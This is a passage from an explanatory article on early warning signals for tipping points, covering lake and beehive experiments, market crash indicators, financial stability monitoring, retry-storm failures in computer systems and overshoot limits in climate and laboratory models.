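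The experiment also tested the method under highly favorable conditions. The researchers knew which change was coming, pushed the lake slowly, took frequent measurements and used a similar lake nearby to rule out the weather as a cause. Carpenter says in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that such intense monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

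Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether anyone could have reversed the change after the warning, though they cite modelling by Biggs and others in which prompt action reverses some shifts and not others. In a later experiment led by Michael Pace, the team gradually added nutrients to a lake and stopped when the indicators passed preset limits, according to the University of Virginia's *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*. Algae growth quickly declined, while a lake that kept receiving nutrients developed a large bloom. The warning came more than two weeks before the bloom. That was enough time because the researchers controlled the nutrients and could stop adding them at once. A government that had to persuade farmers upstream to use less fertiliser would need much longer.

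The speed of the change also affects how easy it is to detect. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, simulated populations under harvesting that increased at 11 rates, including zero. They ran 100 populations at each rate in each of two models, one with a fold and one with a different kind of threshold. They measured warning strength by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if an indicator rises at every step and close to 0 if it has no trend.

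When they compared records of equal length, the last 240 time steps before each collapse, faster increases in harvesting gave stronger signals. The population had moved further towards its threshold within the same number of observations. When they used each population's whole record, the result reversed. Populations under fast-rising pressure collapsed sooner, which left shorter records and weaker signals. (The standard deviation in the second model was an exception, since the rate hardly affected it.)

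A fisheries manager with thirty years of data on a surviving stock has a record like those in the equal-length comparison. A strong signal in it may mean that pressure is rising quickly and little time is left. A weak signal is hard to interpret, because in the short records tau varied widely both among populations under slowly rising pressure and among populations under no pressure.

Detection may be harder outside an experiment designed to favour it, as in honeybee colonies. In a November 2026 study, Proverbio and colleagues found that hive temperature barely separated doomed colonies from survivors. They had first used models to check whether the theory should apply. In the models, a colony approaches a threshold as more foragers die, and its recovery slows. But the trends took about 1,600 days of simulated data to become statistically significant. With one year of data, no lasting signal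 appeared, however often they sampled. Mites and the virus associated with them can destroy a colony within one or two years, so it could be dead long before the signal was clear.

The real data came from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five had heavy mite infestations and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. For each indicator, the researchers compared every collapsing hive with every surviving one and calculated how often the trend was stronger in the collapsing hive. A perfect indicator scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5.

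| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising correlation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Ten hives give only 25 pairs, so these scores are imprecise, but none is close to what a beekeeper would need. Proverbio and colleagues also set an alarm on falling average temperature, using the threshold that best separated the two groups. With readings every 20 minutes, it went off in all ten hives between late August and late October.

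Several of the theory's assumptions probably did not hold. The death rate of foragers may have changed quickly, the temperature fluctuations were already strongly correlated long before any collapse, and temperature did not track the number of bees closely. Nobody recorded exactly when each colony died, so the lead times are unknown. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that an unreliable alert a month early could be useful if it led beekeepers to take preventive action. The action would have to be cheap enough to take in healthy hives too.

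### Rising variability before market crashes

Stock markets are a good place to look for slowing down because daily prices go back more than a century. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, examined three American and two European share indices before major crashes. The longest record, the Dow Jones, covered the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. After removing long-term trends from the prices, they calculated each indicator over a rolling window of 500 trading days and measured its trend during the 250 days before each crash.

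The correlation between successive days showed little or no upward trend before any of the crashes, but the variance generally rose, and it rose strongly before all four Dow Jones crashes. The correlation, e^(−αΔt), depends on the recovery rate α but not on the shock strength σ, while the variance, σ²/(2α), depends on both. Stronger shocks with unchanged recovery would raise only the variance, which could explain these results. Guttal and colleagues conclude that the markets were probably not close to a tipping point, and that increasingly large random shocks pushed them into a crash from further away.

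Rising variability was still a mediocre warning sign. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, the researchers found 16 periods when variability trended very strongly upward (a tau above 0.9). Nine came before a crash or a smaller crisis, and seven were false alarms. This count may overstate the indicator's accuracy, because the researchers started from each signal and looked for the nearest recorded crisis, and some of those crises were minor.

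The lead times varied even more than the outcomes. Guttal and colleagues list leads from three months to five years, and seven of the nine are shorter than a year. Some of their dates imply even shorter leads. The signal before the 1973 oil shock began on 6 September, 57 days before the crisis began on 2 November. The signal before the dot-com crash lasted more than four years, and anyone who sold at the start would have missed most of the boom.

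### Measuring vulnerabilities directly

In his 2013 speech *Monitoring the Financial System*, Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, conceded that neither the Fed nor economists in general had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–09. He distinguished triggers, such as the losses on subprime mortgages in that crisis, from vulnerabilities, a form of fragility that includes heavy borrowing and complex connections between firms.

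The International Monetary Fund (2009) concluded from the same distinction that early warning efforts should look for the weaknesses without which a crisis is unlikely, since nobody can predict the specific event that sets one off. It added that policymakers should then reduce those weaknesses. The Fed still describes its monitoring in these terms in *Purpose and Framework*.

Leverage, the use of borrowed money to buy assets, is the simplest example. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 90. It can lose 10% of the value of its assets before it owes more than it owns. If its debts are 96, it can lose only 4%. The bank's capital, its assets minus its debts, plays the same role as the gap b − a in the lake model, but a supervisor can read it from a balance sheet without waiting for the bank's recovery from shocks to slow down.

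Adrian, Covitz and Liang (2013), in *Financial Stability Monitoring*, propose tracking several such measures across banks, other lenders, asset markets, and households and businesses. Besides leverage, the measures include the use of short-term debt to fund long-term assets, which exposes a lender to a run, and unusually low compensation for taking risk. They warn that vulnerabilities can build up while markets are calm, because lenders borrow more when measured risk is low. Calm is therefore weak evidence that a market is robust, and an indicator based on variance could miss the early part of the build-up.

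Reducing a vulnerability has a cost even if no crisis is coming. In the framework of Adrian and colleagues, heavy borrowing and short-term funding make credit cheaper in normal times and more expensive when a large shock arrives. Under tighter rules, borrowers pay a little more in most years in exchange for a milder crisis. The size of this cost is disputed. Adrian and colleagues cite work by Admati and others arguing that banks could fund themselves with more shareholders' money without making credit more expensive.

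### How early does a financial warning have to come?

Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, argue that an indicator should signal a banking crisis at least one and a half to two years ahead, to leave time for a response. Official data arrive late, and policymakers usually watch a trend for some time before they act. Under Basel III, the international banking rules, banks then have a year to comply when a regulator tells them to build up extra capital. The measures also need time to affect the economy.

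A warning can also come too early. Drehmann and Juselius set the limit at about five years, because booms are popular and a regulator who restrains one for years with no crisis in sight will face growing political pressure. They also want a signal that stays on once it appears, since policymakers are unlikely to act on one that keeps changing.

They tested four indicators on 27 economies with 25 crises, using quarterly data from the early 1980s onwards. They argue that warnings should come at least a year and a half ahead, but their tests counted signals from one year ahead. Two indicators scored close to 1 on the scale used for the beehives. One was the credit-to-GDP gap, how far the ratio of private debt to national income has risen above its long-term trend. The other was the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments.

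The debt service ratio was extremely accurate in the last four quarters before a crisis but less so further ahead, while the credit-to-GDP gap performed well even five years ahead. The final version of the study, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), likewise found the credit gap best at longer horizons and the debt service ratio best at shorter ones. So the debt service ratio was most accurate when most of the time to respond had already passed. In *Do debt service costs affect macroeconomic and financial stability?* (2012), Drehmann and Juselius describe it as very accurate up to one or two years ahead, which would only just meet their own requirement.

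These scores are far better than those for the hives, but there are two reasons for caution. Earlier research had already singled out the credit gap as an indicator that worked well in the past. Several of the 25 crises were also part of the same worldwide episode in 2007–09, so they are not 25 independent tests.

Crises are also rare, so even a good indicator gives many false alarms. Twenty-five crises in 27 economies over about 30 years is roughly 3% per economy per year, or 9% in any three-year period. Suppose, using invented rates, that an indicator gives a warning 80% of the time when a crisis is less than three years away and 10% of the time otherwise. A crisis would follow within three years of only 45% of its warnings, and would also follow 2% of the times it gave no warning.

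Such odds can still guide a decision. In the model that Drehmann and Juselius use, a policymaker should require banks to hold extra capital if the cost is less than the probability of a crisis multiplied by the losses the capital would avoid. If the capital would avoid half the losses from a crisis, it is worth requiring after a warning as long as it costs less than about 22% of those total losses. If it costs less than about 1%, it is worth requiring even without a warning, so the requirement should be permanent. The warning therefore changes the decision only when the cost is between about 1% and 22%.

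### Why a measure of fragility gives no date

The recovery rate, a bank's capital and the credit gap all indicate how fragile a system is now. Repeated measurements may also show a trend, which one might extend to the point where the system tips.

Suppose a lake's recovery rate has fallen from 1 to 0.25 over ten years. If it keeps falling in a straight line, it will reach zero in three years and four months. But near a fold, when outside conditions worsen at a steady pace, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line. In that case, the rate will reach zero in only eight months. The two curves agree at the start and end of the ten years, and halfway through they imply correlations between successive measurements of 0.54 and 0.48. With 100 measurements, the typical error in each estimate is about 0.09, which is too large to tell the curves apart. A response that takes a year would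 be early enough if the rate falls in a straight line, but too late if its square does.

Both dates also assume that conditions keep changing at the same pace. If the flow of nutrients into the lake doubles, the lake will reach the threshold sooner, and if the flow stops, it may never get there. A large enough random fluctuation could tip the lake before either date.

Even a perfectly measured decline in a bank's capital does not determine when the bank will fail. A bank whose capital has fallen from 10% to 4% of its assets can stay at 4% for years and remain profitable. It fails when its assets lose more than 4% of their value, so the timing depends on when a large enough shock arrives.

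## Why do triggers give so little warning?

A system can tip while its recovery rate is still well above zero, through random fluctuations, a single shock or conditions that change faster than it can follow. These three causes differ in what an observer can measure beforehand.

### Fluctuations, shocks and rapid change

In the model dx/dt = c(x − a)(x − b), a system resting at a tips if something carries it past b. Small shocks arrive all the time and mostly cancel out, but occasionally enough of them push in the same direction. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, give the probability of tipping this way within a time T as

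P ≈ 1 − e^(−T/τ)

The average wait τ is proportional to e^(ΔV/σ²), where σ is the strength of the shocks and ΔV measures how strongly the system's feedback resists the move from a to b.

If τ is 100 years, the chance of tipping is about 1% in any one year and just under 10% in a decade. After fifty years without tipping, the chance for the next year is still about 1%. An observer who measured ΔV and σ could estimate this rate, but no measurement could predict the year of tipping.

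The rate is very sensitive to the strength of the shocks. If ΔV/σ² is 10 and σ rises by 20%, the average wait becomes about 21 times shorter, although the recovery rate stays the same. The variance rises by 44%, which looks like critical slowing down. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes count a warning based on that rise as a false alarm, because the threshold is no closer. But the risk of tipping has increased, so the warning would be correct about the risk but wrong about its cause.

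To tell the two cases apart, they suggest measuring recovery directly, for example after a small deliberate disturbance. Global Tipping Points (2023), a report on abrupt change in climate and society, recommends also checking whatever disturbs the system. If a forest's variance rises, researchers should check whether rainfall has also become more variable.

There is less to measure before a single large shock. Sreelatha, Radhakrishnan and Sujith (2026) report the first laboratory demonstration of tipping caused by such a shock in *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system*. They blew air through a metre-long duct past an electrically heated grid, where heat and sound can reinforce each other until the duct hums. When they raised the voltage very slowly, the humming began at about 2.26 volts. When they lowered it, the humming continued down to about 2.08 volts. Between these voltages,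 the duct can be either quiet or humming.

They then set the voltage to 2.16 volts in two ways. When they took 12 minutes to reach it, the duct stayed quiet in all ten trials. When they jumped there from 0.5 volts in 0.3 milliseconds, it began to hum in all ten. Just before the jump, the voltage was less than a quarter of the level at which humming starts by itself, so a monitor checking for a nearby threshold would not have detected one. The researchers had already measured the dangerous range with their slow tests, but they couldn't use it to predict when a jump would come.

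Rapid change can tip a system without any sudden push. Suppose that a and b both move downwards at speed v. The system follows a but lags behind it, which leaves it closer to b. The feedback moves the system fastest when it is halfway between a and b, at a speed of c(b − a)²/4. If v is higher than that, the system can't keep up, and b eventually passes it.

With a recovery rate of 1 per week and a gap of 8 units, the limit is 2 units a week. If conditions suddenly start moving at 3 units a week, b passes the system after about five and a half weeks. If conditions stopped moving at any point before then, the system would return to a.

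Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes write that no slowing down precedes this kind of tipping, while Global Tipping Points says that some warning signs can appear. In the model, whether they appear depends on how v changes. If v rises gradually, the recovery rate of the lagging system falls from 1 per week to 0.71 when v is 1, and to 0.5 when v is 1.5. If v jumps straight to 3, this trend has no time to develop. Either way, an observer can measure v itself, and one who also knew the limit would have had more than five weeks to slow the change.

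### When a slow system tips a fast one

When one system tips, the shock can tip another. Ashwin and colleagues studied this with a pair of equations. The first describes a slow upstream system whose external input rises gradually. The second has the same form but describes a downstream system that responds twenty times faster and whose input depends only on the upstream system's state. Each system has two stable states and moves from the lower to the upper one when its input passes 2. Small random shocks act on both systems.

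The study compared two kinds of coupling. With linear coupling, the downstream input is proportional to the upstream state, so it rises slowly as the upstream system approaches its threshold, then jumps when that system tips. With localised coupling, the downstream input is zero unless the upstream state is between 0 and 1. The upstream state stays below about −1 before tipping and settles near 2 afterwards, so it crosses that range only while the system is tipping.

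For each kind of coupling, they ran 1,000 simulations with random coupling strengths, so that some downstream systems tipped and others didn't. For each prediction time and horizon, they took the first 100 runs that tipped within the horizon and the first 100 that didn't. If they couldn't find 100 of each, they gave no score.

The predictor estimated the downstream recovery rate from the correlation between successive measurements. It fitted a straight line to the square of that rate and extended the line to the end of the horizon. A low value counted as a prediction of tipping. Ashwin and colleagues scored the results on the scale used for the beehives.

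In a single system with a steadily rising input, the predictor did well over short horizons just before tipping, but its score fell quickly at longer horizons. With linear coupling, predictions for the downstream system were worse but still had some skill. With localised coupling, they were no better than chance until the upstream system had begun to tip.

Until the upstream state reaches 0, the downstream record contains no warning of tipping. The downstream input is zero in every run, so a system that is about to tip has the same recovery rate and variance as one that isn't. The runs differ only in how strong the input will be once it starts, which more frequent or more precise downstream measurements would not reveal.

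Once the push starts, the recovery rate begins to fall, which gives a trend to extrapolate, but that trend can last only as long as the upstream event. With the study's parameters, outside conditions take about 44 units of time to make the middle 80% of their change, while the upstream state moves from 0 to 1 in about 0.3 units. If those 44 units were a century, the push would last about eight months.

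It would therefore be better to watch the upstream system, whose tipping is easier to predict. But this would also require knowing how strongly the two systems are coupled, which the downstream record can't show in advance.

Ashwin and colleagues suggest that the Greenland ice sheet and the Atlantic overturning current may be linked in a similar way, because meltwater flows into the ocean fastest while the ice sheet is collapsing. An ice sheet takes a long time to melt, so a warning that comes only during the collapse could still be useful. If the upstream event is a market crash or a power failure, such a warning probably won't be useful.

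Extrapolation can fail in a single system too. In one test, outside conditions worsened almost to the threshold and then eased, and the predictor gave a false alarm. In another, the system had two recovery processes, and the one unrelated to the threshold dominated the record until shortly before tipping.

### Failures that outlast their trigger

In large computer systems, the trigger can be ordinary. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes a pattern called a metastable failure. A system runs in a vulnerable state, where it can handle its normal load but has little spare capacity. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic, briefly overloads it. A feedback loop then keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone.

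*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, a store of recent answers that handles 90% of requests, lets the system serve 3,000 a second. If the cache then fails, all 3,000 requests a second go to the database, and most of them time out. Because the database returns so few answers in time, the cache can't refill, and the overload continues even after the cache is running again.

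Huang and colleagues looked for this pattern in public incident reports from companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In a talk on the study, Huang (2022) said that 21 of the more than 600 reports described metastable failures. These failures were severe, and included at least four of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages over a decade. Outages most often lasted between four and ten hours, and one lasted three days.

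About 45% of the triggers were either engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration changes, or unnoticed bugs. Load spikes contributed to about 35% of incidents, and nearly half of the incidents had more than one trigger. These figures are approximate because companies publish reports mainly on serious failures, and some reports lacked details the researchers needed to confirm the pattern.

The feedback loops were less varied than the triggers. In more than half of the incidents, the loop came from retries, in which a program resends a request that got no answer. Bronson and colleagues regard the loop as the root cause, because many triggers can start the same one. In a commentary on their paper, Brooker (2021) calls this point uncontroversial.

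### A retry storm, step by step

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated server that can answer 35 requests per time step. Clients normally send 30 and resend any request unanswered for four steps. The table uses these figures in a simplified calculation. The server answers requests in the order they arrive, including copies of requests it has already answered. Starting at step 1, a surge doubles the clients' requests to 60 per step for either four or eight steps.

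| End of step | Requests arriving (4-step surge) | Queue (4-step surge) | Requests arriving (8-step surge) | Queue (8-step surge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 8 | 30 | 80 | 60 | 200 |
| 12 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 365 |
| 16 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 465 |

After the four-step surge, the queue is short enough for every request to get its answer in time. No client retries, and the queue is empty again by step 24.

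After the eight-step surge, the clients also go back to 30 new requests per step, but the queue keeps growing. Requests now wait longer than four steps, so clients send each one at least twice, and the server receives 60 or more per step. When these requests reach the front of the queue, the server spends at least half of its capacity on duplicates. It then completes at most 17 or 18 new requests per step, although it can answer 35 and clients make only 30.

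In this calculation, even a five-step surge causes a permanent overload, so the surge has to end within four steps to prevent one. The first retry comes at step 9, so an operator who watched only for retries would notice the problem several steps too late. The length of the queue would give an earlier sign, but the operator would still have to respond within those four steps.

After that point, dealing with the trigger no longer helps. By the end of step 16, a new request waits about 13 steps, long enough for three retries, so the server has to answer it four times. The longer operators take to respond, the more traffic they must turn away to clear the queue. In more than half of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied, engineers had to reduce the load this way.

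Farahbakhsh and colleagues found two ways to prevent the failure. Clients can wait longer after each unsuccessful attempt, which delays some answers, or the server can handle new requests before retries. Both remove the feedback loop, so nobody has to predict the surge.

### Measuring vulnerability before the trigger

Engineers can often calculate whether a computer system is vulnerable while it is still working normally. If a feedback loop can multiply the load by at most w, Huang and colleagues show that the system always recovers once the trigger has gone, provided that

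normal load < capacity / w

This version assumes that the overload doesn't also reduce the system's capacity. If clients may retry twice, they send each request at most three times, so w is 3. A service that can handle 3,000 requests a second is then safe with a normal load below 1,000. If clients may retry without limit, as in the example above, no load is safe.

Staying at the safe load is expensive because a company would need about three times as many servers as its normal traffic requires. Operators therefore often choose to run their systems in the vulnerable state. One database cluster in the survey ran at only 10% to 30% of its capacity and recovered by itself after a large spike.

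A smaller change is sometimes enough. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that handles ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. In the simulation, the load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes. The server recovered when its queue could hold only 35 requests, but with room for 150 it was still overloaded half an hour after the surge.

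The client's timeout explains the difference between long and short queues. The last request in a queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, by which time the client has timed out and sent it again. The last request in a queue of 35 waits 3.5 seconds, which is within the timeout. However, a short queue rejects more requests during a surge.

Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon Web Services, use a quick mathematical model to find risky settings, then check them in more detailed simulations. The quick model's exact numbers can be far from correct, and they consider a stress test on the real service the most credible evidence. None of these steps requires knowing what the next trigger will be.

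### The dispute over VPIN

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The economists David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara later reported that a measure called VPIN had been unusually high before this "flash crash". If they are right, the crash was an exception to the rule that sudden crashes arrive without warning.

VPIN (volume-synchronized probability of informed trading) divides trading into blocks of equal volume, estimates how much of each block came from buyers and how much from sellers, and averages the imbalance over recent blocks. Market makers, the firms that offer to buy and sell throughout the day, build up losing positions when an imbalance lasts. They may then stop trading, which leaves few offers to absorb the next large order.

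López de Prado told a journalist that VPIN could have anticipated the crash "two hours in advance" (Andersen and Bondarenko, *VPIN under Ideal Trade Classification*). Two hours would have been enough for people, not only machines, to respond. He also argued that VPIN would be far more effective than a circuit breaker, which halts trading only once prices are moving fast.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the flash crash*, disputed almost all of this. They found that VPIN reached its record high after the crash, not before it, and that it was a poor predictor of short-term volatility. Its limited predictive power came mostly from a mechanical link with trading intensity. In a reply, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) called these conclusions incorrect, arguing that their critics had tested a method they do not advocate and that independent research supports their own results.

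VPIN could have passed an alarm level before the crash and still peaked after it, so the timing of the peak doesn't show whether VPIN gave a warning. To test that, researchers would have to fix the alarm level and the horizon in advance, then count how often VPIN passed the level on days without a crash.

The link with trading intensity is a more serious objection. Markets tend to be volatile when trading is heavy, so a measure that rises with trading will seem to predict volatility even if it adds nothing to a simple count of trades. Andersen and Bondarenko therefore want any such measure to outperform suitable benchmarks before anyone adopts it. Until VPIN passes such a test, the claim of a two-hour warning rests on one crash that researchers examined afterwards. Even if the claim is correct, VPIN detected growing fragility and did not identify the trigger.

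### Triggers with a date

Some triggers don't need to be forecast, because people schedule them. In eight of the 21 incidents that Huang and colleagues list, the triggers included a deliberate action by the operator, such as a configuration change, a software release, maintenance or a restart. In December 2021, a planned capacity increase at Amazon Web Services activated a hidden bug, which caused a load spike and then a wave of retries. The outage lasted more than nine hours.

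Other scheduled triggers occur when many programs or people act at once. Charapko (2024) describes an application in which every active client ran a heavy database operation at the same time each day, until the database stopped working. Starting each client at a random time would spread out the load. In financial markets, futures and options expire on dates that exchanges publish long in advance, so traders know when they will all have to close or renew their positions.

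A schedule shows when a possible trigger will occur, but not whether it will start a cascade. Suppose a company releases ten software changes a day and one in a thousand starts a cascade, or about one every hundred days. If the company treated each release as a warning, it would have 999 false alarms for every correct one, far too many to justify shutting down the service each time. It can still take minor precautions, such as keeping an engineer on duty and having the previous version ready to restore.

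It can also choose when to release. If the service exceeds its safe load during four busy hours a day, releases can go out in the other twenty, when the system would recover from a brief overload by itself. However, an urgent security fix may not be able to wait, and a release at a quiet hour can introduce a fault that appears only under heavy load. In four of the 21 incidents, the triggers included an existing bug that had gone unnoticed.

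## How long is there to act after a threshold is crossed?

A system takes time to change after it crosses a threshold. The feedback that carries it to a new state is weak at first, and while it stays weak, a response can still bring the system back. How long the feedback stays weak depends on the system. The point of no return also depends on how quickly people can reverse the conditions that pushed the system across the threshold.

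Reinette Biggs, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock simulated a lake fishery in a 2009 study of this problem, which the Stockholm Resilience Centre summarises in *Turning back from the brink*. They developed their model from a series of whole-lake experiments, according to *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions: A Generalized Modeling Approach*. If people catch too many predatory fish, the smaller fish that the predators eat take over the lake.

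Managers can change fishing pressure quickly, and in the model, cutting it could still avert a shift that had already begun. Shoreline habitat recovers slowly, so managers who relied on restoring it had to start long before the shift.

Biggs and colleagues also tested whether warning indicators, such as rising variability, would come early enough. The indicators increased sharply only once the shift had begun. There was still time to cut fishing if managers acted immediately, but it was usually too late to restore habitat. Biggs and colleagues therefore recommend research into what indicator level should prompt action, so that managers don't have to wait for a clear rise.

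### The inverse-square law

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived a formula for how long conditions can stay beyond a fold before the system tips. A brief crossing is safe if

d · R · t² ≤ 16

Here R is the largest excess over the threshold and t is the time spent beyond it. The constant d describes the system and equals the squared recovery rate divided by the remaining distance to the threshold, measured just before the crossing.

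The simplest example is

dx/dt = λ + x²

where λ stands for outside conditions and the threshold is at λ = 0. While λ is negative, the system has a stable resting point at −√(−λ) and an unstable one at +√(−λ). The gap between them gives a recovery rate of 2√(−λ). Its square is four times the distance to the threshold, so d = 4.

Once λ is positive, both resting points are gone and x keeps rising, but slowly at first. If λ is 0.01 and x is close to 0, x gains only about 0.01 per unit of time. If λ falls below zero again, the resting points reappear, and the system returns to the stable one as long as x has not yet passed the unstable one.

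To find the limit, suppose λ rises to R and falls again along a parabola, with time s measured from the peak:

λ = R(1 − 4s²/t²)

On the border between returning and tipping, x rises in a straight line, x = ks. Putting this into the equation for dx/dt gives

k = R − 4Rs²/t² + k²s²

Both sides are equal at every moment only if k = R and k² = 4R/t². Together these give R · t² = 4, or

t = 2/√R

An excess of 0.01 therefore allows 20 units of time, and an excess of 0.04 allows 10. Four times the excess halves the time.

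The unit can be a millisecond or a year, depending on how fast the system recovers. If conditions normally lie a distance D below the threshold, and the recovery rate there is α, the law becomes approximately

t = (4/α) · √(D/R)

If the excess is D/25, t is 20/α. When the recovery rate α is 1 per year, t is 20 years, which is long enough to pass a law and enforce it. At 1 per millisecond, it is 20 milliseconds, too short for any person to react.

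The law is an approximation for when conditions exceed the threshold by a small amount and change slowly compared with the system's recovery. It also leaves out random shocks. When Ritchie and colleagues added them, the system could tip even if conditions only came close to the threshold, and it became almost certain to tip if conditions changed slowly enough relative to the size of the shocks. Using the law also requires knowing where the threshold is, because otherwise neither d nor R can be calculated from a measured recovery rate.

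### How long could the monsoon survive?

Ritchie and colleagues tested the law on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon. In summer the land is warmer than the ocean, which draws in moist wind. The moisture falls as rain and releases heat, which warms the land further and strengthens the wind. If the region reflects too much sunlight, for example because of haze from burning fuel and wood, the land warms less and the monsoon can shut down.

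The region currently reflects about 47% of sunlight, and the threshold in the model is about 53%. If the share peaks half a percentage point above the threshold, the monsoon can survive about 30 years above it. If the share peaks two points above, the limit is about 15 years. The law predicts limits of 32 and 16 years. For a peak 2.7 points above, the law predicts 13.6 years, compared with 12.7 in the model. The law overestimates the limit as the excess grows.

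Ritchie and colleagues present these numbers as an illustration, because the model is too simple to guide policy. They note that haze is a regional problem, so governments could reduce it without a worldwide agreement.

### The point of no return for different responses

The time t covers the whole crossing, including the time conditions take to return. A response therefore has to take effect well before t has passed, and how much earlier depends on what the response does.

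In the equation above, suppose λ has been rising steadily by 0.002 per unit of time when it crosses zero. If nobody acts, x runs away about 18.6 units of time after the crossing. The table gives the latest time at which each of four responses can take effect and still prevent this.

| Response | Latest time after the crossing |
|---|---|
| Stop λ from rising further | 0 |
| Lower λ at an eighth of the speed at which it rose | 3.3 |
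| Lower λ as fast as it rose | 8.1 |
| Return λ to −0.25 at once | 16.6 |

λ can be lowered slowly, as in restoring a shoreline, or brought back down at once, as in closing a fishery. Stopping its rise after the crossing only delays tipping, because λ stays above zero. If λ stops rising five time units after the crossing, x runs away after about 25 units instead of 18.6, and that delay may be long enough for a stronger response.

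If λ rises eight times as fast, the times in the table fall by only about half. But λ gets about four times as far past the threshold before x runs away, so it has further to return.

A late response may have to be stronger than an early one, or act on a different target. *Switch of Sensitivity Dynamics Revealed with DyGloSA Toolbox* describes a simulation of cell death in which changing either of two reaction rates by 20% saves the cell during the first 600 minutes. After that, the change has to be about 100%. Between about 700 and 900 minutes, other reaction rates become the better targets, and changes of 15–40% are enough. Later still, some of these other rates have to change by 400–600%, and for the rest no change is large enough.

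### Large excesses

The inverse-square law can badly overestimate the time available when conditions go far beyond the threshold. Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, found an exact answer for conditions that jump from a distance D below the threshold to R above it, stay there and then jump back. For the equation above, the longest safe crossing is

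t = (2/√R) · arctan(√(D/R))

The table compares this with the inverse-square law for D = 1.

| Excess R | Inverse-square law | Exact limit for a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 29 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

For a small excess, a sudden jump allows more time than a gradual crossing, because the system starts further from danger and conditions return all the way at once. For a large excess, x moves at a speed of about R from the start, so it takes about 2√D/R to cover the distance of 2√D to the unstable resting point. Doubling a large excess therefore halves the time. Doubling a small one shortens it by only about 30%.

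Enache and colleagues found that the change begins when the excess is about as large as the normal distance to the threshold. For other kinds of overshoot, the allowed time falls at a rate between 1/√R and 1/R, depending on how gradually conditions approach the threshold and move away from it. They conclude that overshoots, especially high and fast ones, are less safe than researchers had thought.

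### When one system pushes another across

Conditions sometimes move back across a threshold without any response. In one of Ashwin and colleagues' tests, a slow upstream system pushes a fast downstream one only while the upstream system is itself tipping. In such cases, the push may end soon enough for the downstream system to recover even after crossing its threshold.

Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026), in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, adapted the inverse-square law to pairs of coupled systems. With weak coupling, the downstream system never crosses its threshold. With stronger coupling, it crosses the threshold but returns, and with even stronger coupling, it tips.

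A slower upstream system can make the downstream system safer or less safe, depending on how the two are coupled. If the push on the downstream system depends on the upstream system's state, a slower change keeps the downstream system beyond its threshold for longer, and the range of coupling strengths that allow a safe crossing shrinks. If the push depends on how fast the upstream state is changing, a slower change also weakens the push. For example, if an ice sheet takes twice as long to melt, half as much meltwater enters the ocean each year, and the downstream system can withstand roughly twice the coupling strength.

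Sinet and colleagues applied this to two simplified climate models. In one, a collapse of the Atlantic overturning current reduces rainfall over the Amazon. The current briefly drops below its final collapsed strength, so the forest can cross its threshold temporarily. In tests of coupling strengths from 0 to 0.88, the forest stayed within its threshold below 0.55, crossed and recovered at 0.57, and tipped at 0.62. The range for a safe crossing is too narrow to rely on. The formula also overestimated this range when the current collapsed faster, because the dip in the current's strength was too lopsided to fit a parabola.

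In the other model, meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic current. At the estimated coupling strength, the current doesn't cross its threshold if the ice sheet takes more than about 2,355 years to collapse. If the collapse takes between 1,810 and 2,355 years, the current crosses the threshold but recovers, and if it takes less time, the current tips. Present-day estimates put the collapse time above the upper limit, so the current wouldn't cross. The 545 years between the two limits are a range of possible collapse times, not a period in which people could act.

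Neither model includes random shocks or any effect of the downstream system on the upstream one.

### When the warning comes after the threshold

The faster conditions change, the less time a warning gives. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, measured this in a heated duct like the one Sreelatha and colleagues used. They raised the voltage at different speeds and timed how far ahead of the humming each indicator gave a warning. Doubling the speed shortened the warning time by about 41% for the correlation between successive measurements and by about 44% for the Hurst exponent, which measures how irregular a signal is. The variance was almost useless as a warning because it rose only when the humming began.

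These times end when the duct starts to hum, rather than when it crosses the threshold. When the voltage rises quickly, the duct stays quiet after the crossing because the sound takes time to build up. A warning can therefore come before the humming starts and still be too late for some responses.

Radhakrishnan, Pavithran and colleagues (2025), in *Early warnings are too late when parameters change rapidly*, tested which responses still worked. Their duct began humming at 2.18 volts when they raised the voltage very slowly, and stopped at 1.95 volts when they lowered it. A computer calculated the Hurst exponent from 0.4 seconds of sound at a time. The exponent is usually between 0.4 and 0.6 in a quiet duct and close to 0 in a humming one, and the alarm went off when it fell below 0.2. An alarm level of 0.3 gave earlier warnings, but many of them were false.

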